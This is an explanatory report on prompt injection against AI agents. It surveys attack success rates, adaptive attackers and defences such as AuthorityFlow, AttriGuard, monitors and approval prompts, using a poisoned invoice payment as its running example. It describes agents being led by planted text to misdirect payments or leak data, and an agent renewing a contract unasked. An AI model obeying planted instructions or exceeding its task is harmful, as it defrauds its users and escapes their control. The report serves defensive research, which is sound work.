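The reported attack success rates exclude four scenarios from an initial round, so they cover at most 37. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate at 0.5%, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%.

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. At least one succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

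Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because the organisers built their scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, the simulated scenarios used for the other agents may somewhat overstate their vulnerability in real use.

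More capable models were not reliably safer. Across 13 models, the correlation between scores on a graduate-level science test and attack success rates was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test but had quite different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

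### Why the rates are an upper bound

Participants knew much more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation so far, see which tools the agent had used, and look up the exact tool call and arguments they needed to make it produce. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant usually doesn't know what the user will ask, or which other message to target. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters that some normally run alongside their models.

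For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in the real world. The single-turn limit matters because participants could not reword instructions after each refusal within one conversation, as the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* did.

The bound applies to the attacker's knowledge but not to their skill. A model's attack success rate is an average over everyone who attacked it, including beginners. Participants could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and the rest counted as failures. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. The best attackers could therefore have had success rates well above a model's average.

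An average success rate across all attempts doesn't show how much attacks differ in strength. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

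### Newer models on the follow-up benchmark

Gray Swan and its partners have since turned attacks from later competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports on the model's abilities and risks. It used a version of the benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The same rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

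By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against that model and 9.2% of the time against the best competitor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most other companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was still vulnerable mainly when operating a computer, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.0% for tool use.

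The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% on the benchmark's September version. The scenarios and attacks had changed, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse, and figures from different versions can't be read as a trend. The competition's 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 isn't comparable with either figure, because the competition counted every attempt participants made and usually required concealment.

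The comparison between companies also needs care. Anthropic tested its models without the safeguards it normally adds against prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some, which would favour the competitors. However, Anthropic proposed the original competition, and Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on its own models for robustness research. A company that trains on these attacks may improve more against this style of attack than against an unfamiliar one. Anthropic now leaves out models that were targets in the competitions behind the benchmark, because attackers tailored their attacks to those models.

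Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, says the model is similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, is much better at ignoring hidden commands than its predecessor, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1, so even the September figures are for a model one version behind.

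### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Claude Opus 5 in July, p was 0.2%, or 0.002. Fifteen attempts would give 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured figure was 2.0%. The same calculation overshoots for each of the other models with published rates for one and 15 attempts:

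| Benchmark version | Model | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

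Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, but not the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. A more likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance per attempt in 4% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 0.2%. At least one of fifteen attempts succeeds in about 54% of the vulnerable scenarios and in none of the others, so the overall rate is only about 2.1%. Repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts because many of them are made in scenarios where the attack can't work.

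Another of Anthropic's July tests shows this clustering directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of them, or about 15, succeeded against Claude Opus 5. All the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would probably have been spread across about nine of them. Someone using an assistant in a setting like the vulnerable scenario would face a much higher risk than the 0.54% average.

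The measured figure can also exceed the formula's prediction if the attacker learns from each failure. In the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of successful attacks or become much more efficient overall. Repeated attempts make real attackers more likely to be detected, a limit that the formula does not include.

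Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.2% success rate, that would give two successes on average. This probably overstates the danger of an ordinary mass email, because the benchmark's attacks fit particular scenarios, but a low success rate per attempt may still be too high for a widely used product.

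A successful attack may also fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. Testing each attack once, as the competition did, gives an imprecise estimate of how often that attack succeeds.

### Attackers that train on the test

Defences tested on fixed attacks have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and reinforcement learning, with some human input. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the new model.

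In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports that in September this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A safeguard that scans tool results for planted instructions reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

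Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually can't train on the exact task a user will set, or make 200 attempts at it. The 90.93% is therefore no better an estimate of everyday risk than the benchmark's 0.2%, but it does show that Claude Opus 5's low benchmark rate depended partly on which attacks the benchmark used.

The stronger attacker also exposed a problem with another safeguard, which sent much of the work to a model that was easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that sends requests it flags as possible hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, it rerouted about 64% of requests. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, and every success was against Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is not a clean comparison of the two models, though, because the classifier decided which requests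 each one received.

Extended thinking reduced attack success in some tests but not others. Gray Swan found that its earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had allowed Claude 5 models to think. After the correction, Shade's success rate against Claude Opus 5 in computer use was 3.57% without thinking and 0.18% with it. The stronger coding attacker succeeded slightly more often when the model used thinking, at 90.93% compared with 84.94% without it. Most models in the original competition ran with thinking off, so some might have had different rates in normal use.

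The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's July browser test. This result depended on auto mode, which scans incoming content and blocks dangerous tool calls. Without those safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with up to 2.3% of browser tasks being vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, so the test does not show that the problem is solved.

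### Training models to resist

Anthropic usually reports results with and without added safeguards, and these show that most of the gains in these tests came from changes to the models themselves. One way to make a model more resistant is to train it on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, a method in which models learn by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacks to find weaknesses and make its models more robust before wider release. It built GPT-Red because human testing could not keep up and its latest models had reached the limit of the commonly used robustness tests.

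Training a model to resist these attacks doesn't guarantee a low success rate. The competition's models with downloadable weights included SecAlign 70B, a Meta model that researchers had trained specifically to ignore planted instructions. As a group, these models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, which had received much broader safety training.

### Steering a model's internal activity

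Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. *CounterSteer*, which Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published in September 2026, is based on the idea that a model represents text differently when it is about to treat that text as an instruction. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers. Russinovich compared these numbers in pairs of cases, one where the model followed a planted instruction and one where it resisted. The average difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to "treat this as an instruction".

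CounterSteer then pushes every token of a tool's result away from that direction:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here h is the model's original list of numbers for a token and h′ is the changed one. The direction of the push is d, its strength is set by α, and σ is how much the numbers normally vary along d. Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of h as a vector, keeps the overall size the same. The method applies the change to every tool result, suspicious or not, so an attacker has no detector to fool. Like the role probes of Ye and colleagues, it requires access to the model's internal activity.

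A direction can be associated with following instructions without causing the model to follow them. Russinovich therefore tested whether models followed fewer planted instructions when he subtracted the direction and more when he added it. Four of the five models passed both tests. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already followed every planted instruction in the test, so its rate couldn't rise. He also checked that the models had not simply stopped calling tools.

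On the AgentDojo benchmark, undefended models carried out the attacker's goal in 10–49% of cases. The defence CounterSteer reduced this to 0.6–7.9%, and the models kept 93–100% of their benign utility, with larger losses on some tasks that required reasoning about the tool results. An attacker that adapted to the defence succeeded more often, though CounterSteer still reduced its success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. Other defences stopped more attacks on the more capable models, but they either lost 22–89% of benign utility or required retraining.

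*CounterSteer* reports separate results for tool hijacking, where the attacker chooses the tool, and parameter manipulation, where the attacker changes only an argument. The defence largely stopped tool hijacking but only partly reduced parameter manipulation, a weakness that a combined success rate would have hidden.

The difference seems to come from when the model makes the decision. Russinovich could detect tool hijacking in the model's activity on the planted text as it read the tool result, but his probes could detect parameter manipulation only later, when the model was writing the argument's value. Steering at that point didn't remove the problem either. In his tests, only retraining with SecAlign did, which suggests that a model can learn to resist these attacks even though steering along one direction isn't enough.

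Even that result concerns planted text that tries to influence a tool-call argument, so it doesn't cover a forged invoice. Russinovich recommends controls on where each argument comes from.

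## Can checking each tool call before it runs stop them?

Tool-call validation means checking a proposed call and its arguments before the call runs. It can stop most parameter poisoning, but only if it verifies who had the authority to set each value. One such check cut the attack success rate from 93.06% to 9.03% in a test of 144 cases. Checks of only a call's format, tool or purpose miss many poisoned values, and so do people who approve calls by hand.

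### Four checks on the October payment

Suppose an attacker's email has led the assistant to put the wrong account number in its payment for the October invoice. The software holds the call before running it and applies four checks, each of which needs more information than the one above it:

| Check | Question | Result for the changed account number |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Does the call have the right arguments, of the right types? | Passes, because the attacker's account number is a real one |
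| Permitted tool and destination | May the assistant use this tool and send money to this account? | Passes, unless the company keeps a list of approved payees |
| Fit with the user's task | Does the call do something the user asked for? | Passes, because the user asked for this payment |
| Authority of the source | Did the source of each value have the authority to set it? | Fails, because only the supplier record may set the account number |

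A list of approved payees would catch this attack at the second check. It works because somebody has already decided which accounts are genuine, so it is a simple form of the fourth check. But it would also stop the first payment to every new supplier, and it would miss an attack that swapped one approved supplier's account for another's.

### Checks on formats and tools

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested defences against attacks that change a value in a tool call the task needs. In one of their 90 cases, a buyer's evidence in a dispute states a larger refund than the order record allows. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

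Progent, a defence in which a language model writes rules about the tools and argument formats a task may use, reduced this only to 15.4%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 95.3% to 74.9%. Another defence, DRIFT, compares each call with a planned series of tools and a checklist of arguments. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, agents protected by Progent or DRIFT proposed 173 calls that would have carried out the attack, and the defences blocked 11 of them. All 11 blocks came from rules about arguments, because the attacks used tools that the task needed and that the rules about tools therefore allowed.

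Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, compared three checks on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. With no defence, only one of 43 attacks succeeded. That attack still succeeded when software validated the arguments, and when a second language model judged each call against the user's request. It failed when the software offered only the tools that the request needed. The judge raised the share of ordinary tasks that failed from 7.7% to 11.5%. Shaw acknowledges that one successful attack is too few to show which check is best.

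The same paper shows that a test can overcount successful attacks if it checks only tool names. Some scoring methods count an attack as successful whenever the agent uses the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task also needed that tool. When Shaw rescored the same runs using the tool calls' arguments, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. A defence that checks only tool names likewise can't distinguish an attacker's call from a legitimate one if both use the same tool.

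### Checks on the user's task

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether each risky call fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see tool results, which may contain planted text, or the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier toward a bad decision.

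This makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but the classifier still can't determine where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, the user never mentioned a job number, and the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it or made it up. The same would apply to the account number for the October invoice. A lenient classifier would allow both the genuine payment and the poisoned one, while a classifier that rejected every value the user hadn't typed would block both.

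In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so it had few successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI's comparable mode made a bigger difference, reducing the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft, fraud and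 phishing, so these results don't show how well either mode detects a wrong value in a payment the user wanted.

### AttriGuard's causal test

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, also checks whether a call fits the user's task, but does so by running the agent again. It tests whether the call depends on outside text telling the agent what to do:

1. The agent reads the outside text as usual and proposes a call.
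2. Another language model rewrites the outside text so that it has less power to direct the agent. For example, it turns commands into third-person statements and structured data into ordinary sentences.
3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same history of actions but the rewritten text.
4. If the call appears again, it runs. If it doesn't, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

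When the second run uses the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the task. This prevents small differences in wording from blocking legitimate work.

The rerun is a practical substitute for a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes call c after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the same probability for an ideal version of the text that keeps the facts but no longer steers the agent. Suppose a planted request raises the probability of forwarding an email from 1% to 60%. The control effect is the natural logarithm of 60, about 4.1. For a payment the user asked for, the probability might be 95% with the original text and 90% with the ideal version, which gives about 0.05. Commercial models don't provide these probabilities for whole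 calls, so AttriGuard only checks whether the agent still proposes the call.

No fixed attack tested on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard, but the defence made tasks take about three times as long. In a further test by He and colleagues, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.56% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84% with Llama 3.3 70B. In every success, the attacker got the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass as a sensible way to look for more information.

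AttriGuard should therefore be good at catching an unrelated request planted in the October invoice, such as one to forward the user's email. It is less suited to catching a changed account number, because its rewriting deliberately preserves facts such as recipients and amounts. If the rewritten email still contains the attacker's account number, the agent may propose the same payment to the attacker both times.

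### How AuthorityFlow checks the source

Wang and colleagues designed AuthorityFlow to apply the fourth check, using their definition of source authority. It has three stages.

AuthorityFlow first decides which sources may settle which facts. It divides each tool result into parts according to where the text came from and who can change it, and labels each part's trust level as high, low or unknown. It then combines these levels with the user's request and the tools' descriptions to work out A_T(r, f), which is 1 if source r may settle fact f for task T. It freezes these decisions before it examines any proposed value, so neither the value nor the agent's later justification for it can change them.

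The next stage traces each argument to its evidence. For the payment's account number, AuthorityFlow would need to establish which supplier the user wants to pay and what that supplier's account number is. It looks for the text that supports each fact and records where that text came from.

Finally, AuthorityFlow requires both support and authority for each fact:

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f)

S(E, f) is 1 if the evidence E supports fact f. Auth(E, f) is 1 if every source behind that evidence is allowed to settle f. An argument passes only if V(f) is 1 for every fact it depends on, and the call runs only if all its important arguments pass.

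The poisoned October payment would give these results:

| Fact | Evidence | Support | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which supplier to pay | The invoice email names the supplier | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| The supplier's account number | The email states the attacker's number | 1 | 0 | Fails |

AuthorityFlow would block the payment, even if the assistant claimed that the attacker's number came from the supplier record. The record has the authority to determine the account number, but it contains a different one, so the support would be 0.

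### The FactAuthBench results

Wang and colleagues tested AuthorityFlow on FactAuthBench, a set of 144 paired cases that they built from AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace settings. Each pair has the same user task with and without the attacker's content. They compared AuthorityFlow with seven other defences:

- Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result.
- Spotlighting marks tool results as outside data.
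- IPIGuard plans the order of tool calls in advance.
- MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked, and looks for calls that it makes anyway.
- AttriGuard and DRIFT work as described above, and DRIFT also removes planted instructions.
- CaMeL tracks where values come from and applies security policies to them.

In the table, utility under attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completed despite the attacker's content. AuthorityFlow's optional repair step proposes a new value for a blocked call and checks the call again.

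| Defence | Attack success: Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success: GPT-4o | Benign utility: Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility: GPT-4o | Utility under attack: Qwen3.6-27B | Utility under attack: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 57.64% | 90.28% | 81.94% | 3.47% | 27.78% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 43.06% | 86.81% | 79.17% | 2.78% | 25.00% |
| AttriGuard | 73.61% | 46.53% | 86.11% | 76.39% | 14.58% | 34.03% |
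| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 52.08% | 91.67% | 83.33% | 20.83% | 34.72% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 59.72% | 92.36% | 84.72% | 25.69% | 30.56% |
| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 67.36% | 70.83% | 81.94% | 16.67% | 20.14% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 37.50% | 86.11% | 79.86% | 44.44% | 36.81% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 5.56% | 82.64% | 73.61% | 27.08% | 20.83% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 5.56% | 84.72% | 75.00% | 58.33% | 60.42% |
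| CaMeL | 0.69% | 2.08% | 43.75% | 39.58% | 29.17% | 26.39% |

With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B model, AuthorityFlow cut successful attacks from 134 to 13, while the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 130 to 119. With CaMeL, only one attack succeeded, but the agent completed just 63 ordinary tasks. AuthorityFlow therefore offers a better balance for an assistant that people expect to finish its work.

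However, blocking a poisoned payment leaves the supplier unpaid. Without the repair step, the agent completed only 27.08% of user tasks under attack. Repair raised this to only 58.33%, though it didn't let more attacks through.

### Why defences against planted instructions do poorly

In He and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded an average of 0.26% of the time against MELON and never against AttriGuard. On FactAuthBench with Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded 79.17% of the time against MELON and 73.61% against AttriGuard. The tests used different models, so the difference in attacks doesn't explain the whole gap, but parameter poisoning removes the signs that these defences rely on.

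Spotlighting helps a model treat outside text as data instead of instructions, but in parameter poisoning the agent can do this and still copy the wrong account number. MELON looks for calls that don't depend on the user's request, but the poisoned payment does depend on it, because the user asked the agent to pay an invoice. IPIGuard plans the calls in advance, but the agent still has to look up the account number later.

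Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they wrote attacks that sought the same harmful result in different ways. DRIFT's filter for planted content reduced the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but attacks that made false claims about the current state of affairs, such as the size of an authorised refund, still succeeded 12.1% of the time. In the runs they examined closely, the filter completely removed at least 78% of the attacks that stated an outcome. It completely removed no more than about a third of the false claims about the current state or about what a displayed value meant, which look much like the ordinary information an agent needs.

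Without a defence, attacks in that research succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 93.06% on FactAuthBench. One likely reason is that every request in that research either settled the decision the attacker targeted or named the record or procedure that settled it, so the models had something to check against. The models were also different. If clear requests do account for much of the gap, users could reduce the risk by writing requests such as "pay the October invoice to the account in the supplier record".

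The best evidence that source authority matters comes from a version of AuthorityFlow that checked whether the evidence supported each value, but not whether the source had the authority to provide it. Attacks succeeded against this version in 62.50% of cases, compared with 9.03% for the full system. An email from an attacker that contains the attacker's account number counts as support for that number, so checking for support alone often approves it.

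Removing the support check instead raised the attack success rate to 28.47%. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that gave each source a fixed level of trust rather than setting its authority for each task. This version's attack success rate was 7.64%, about the same as the full system's, but benign utility fell from 82.64% to 59.72%. Setting authority for each task therefore mainly helps the agent do its ordinary work.

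### Limits of the evidence for AuthorityFlow

FactAuthBench is small. Even if its cases were a random sample of real attacks, 13 successes in 144 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 15% (95% confidence interval). All the cases come from AgentDojo's four simulated settings. The results also cover no frontier models. Qwen3.6-27B is fairly small and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might be harder to mislead in the first place.

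AuthorityFlow also relies on a language model to verify the values. With the same agent, attack success rose from the published 9.03% to 15.28% when GPT-4o was the verifier and 24.31% when Llama 3.3 70B was. Benign utility fell to 75.69% and 62.50% respectively. A company would therefore have to test its own verifier rather than rely on the published figure.

Attackers could target the verifier. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier to protect it from planted text, but AuthorityFlow has to read that text to trace where a value came from. Its frozen decisions limit what an attacker can change, but the verifier still has to judge whether the evidence supports a fact. Wang and colleagues say the verifier needs to be more robust against complex adversarial reasoning. They also warn that ambiguous requests and incomplete tool descriptions make it harder to decide which sources have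 authority.

Other systems try to leave less to a language model's judgement. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a process that first looks for an exact match between an argument and the user's words or an earlier tool result. It uses a language model only if simpler rules can't identify the argument's source. If an argument carries authority and its source is ambiguous, the system assigns it low trust. An exact match would be easy to find for an account number, but much harder for a summary or a date that the agent worked out.

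*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) has a language model declare an allowed source for each security-critical argument, such as the user's exact words or the output of a named tool. According to its instructions, the checker silently skips any argument that lacks a policy, which would let an attacker through. *ToolFence* labels each value as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. These labels may be too coarse for an inbox, since a supplier's email and a stranger's email come from the same tool.

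### Checking where private data goes

A value can come from a source with the authority to set it and still be something the recipient shouldn't see. For example, if the assistant puts the user's bank balance in a payment's message field, the balance may be accurate and come from the bank's own record, even though the payee shouldn't see it. Dong and colleagues propose a reference monitor for this problem, which is a component that every call must pass through before it runs.

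Their monitor takes its rules from the software around the model and ignores claims about authorisation made by the model or found in documents. Each registered tool has a fixed destination and a list of permitted argument fields. The current task supplies the purpose, and each protected piece of data has a record of its source and permitted uses. The monitor searches every argument for protected data and checks whether that data may go to that destination, in that field, for that purpose. If several decisions apply, the monitor follows the strictest one.

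The monitor can also detect values derived from private data, but only if someone has registered the calculation in advance. For example, it could block the word "premium" in a marketing call if the system had used the customer's income to choose it. It would miss most paraphrases, since a search for the user's exact bank balance would not match "plenty left in the account".

Dong and colleagues checked the monitor on 12 existing synthetic sessions. It blocked all 12 prohibited calls in one test, and in another it blocked all nine prohibited calls and ran all three authorised ones. The monitor followed its rules when it had complete information about the data, but these tests did not measure how well it would work with a real agent.

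A more cautious way to handle derived data is to track where files come from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that treats a new file as derived from everything the agent used to make it (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then tries to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, but the monitor can detect the problem from the file's history.

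With this monitor blocking calls, attacked runs that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for Qwen3 8B. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs. Both models are small. The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent has done. In a test where part of that record was missing, blocking uncertain cases reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks to 76.7%.

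### Asking the user to approve

Many products leave the final check to the user but often show too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do.

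Hossain and colleagues tested how much better information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
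| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing the exact arguments helped, but people still approved over 40% of the unsafe actions. For the October payment, the exact arguments would include the attacker's account number, which wouldn't help someone who doesn't know the right one. Linking the facts together seemed to reduce approvals further, but the adjusted reduction between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half the requests participants saw were unsafe, whereas real users rarely see an unsafe request and may pay less attention.

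Anthropic's data suggest that users' attention fades. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The rejection rate among testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

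The company ran this study itself and published it to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But the danger was visible in the text of the command, while an attacker's account number looks as ordinary as a genuine one, so people would probably do no better with the October payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests that when software practitioners keep approving an agent's requests, the reason may be habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

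Users who set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts may let through more actions that go beyond an agent's task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved every action individually let through about 40% of those seven, while people who had set rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading private data let through about 60%.

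The rules did less than expected because people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved most of the actions that went too far. Of the 148 such actions that ran, only 15 ran automatically under a rule.

Approval is likely to be more useful when it follows an automated check. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which the monitor lacks evidence, and He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm calls that AttriGuard flags instead of blocking them. For the October invoice, the prompt could show the account number from the email beside the one in the supplier record. The software should also tie the user's approval to the exact call, as Dong and colleagues do, so that any later change to an argument cancels it. Users would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every action, although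 a supplier who had really changed banks would also trigger one.

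## How much does restricting an agent's access and data flows help?

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage an attack can do and stops most attacks that need a tool or destination outside the user's task. It can't make every permitted call safe, because a task may need the same permission that the attacker wants to use. Controls that track each piece of data can stop some attacks that use permitted calls, but agents then complete fewer tasks. In a test of one such system, Microsoft's FIDES, no attack succeeded, but agents completed an average of 50% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% without protection.

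### What least privilege means for an agent

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. For the October payment, the assistant has to read the invoice and the supplier's record, then make one payment. It doesn't need to delete email, edit supplier records or open last year's tax return.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, recommends several controls of this kind:

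- Credentials should expire quickly and work only for one task and one service. The software around the agent should keep them out of the model's context.
- Permission to read should not bring permission to write. A coding agent that can propose a change, for example, should not automatically be able to deploy it.
- A company should grant individual tools, because connecting an agent to a service doesn't authorise everything the service can do. A connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to change it after an update.
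- The system that runs the agent should limit where it can send data.

The guide also distinguishes stopping an agent from revoking its access. Another service may still hold a valid credential after a task ends, and revoking that credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Even narrow limits can allow actions the user didn't mean to authorise. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments. The example involves no attacker, but an attacker could use planted text to exploit the same gap between what an agent is allowed to do and what its task covers.

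### Removing one of the three conditions

An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three of Willison's conditions, so removing any one of them blocks the theft. Each removal costs the user something different:

| What the agent loses | Why the theft fails | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent has nothing private to leak | Help with their own email, files and accounts |
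| Untrusted content | The attacker's text never reaches the agent | Help with web pages and with email from strangers |
| Outside communication | The data has no way out | Sending messages and opening arbitrary web addresses |

Willison lists more than a dozen products that leaked data in this way. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by removing the third condition, the route for sending data out. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions together.

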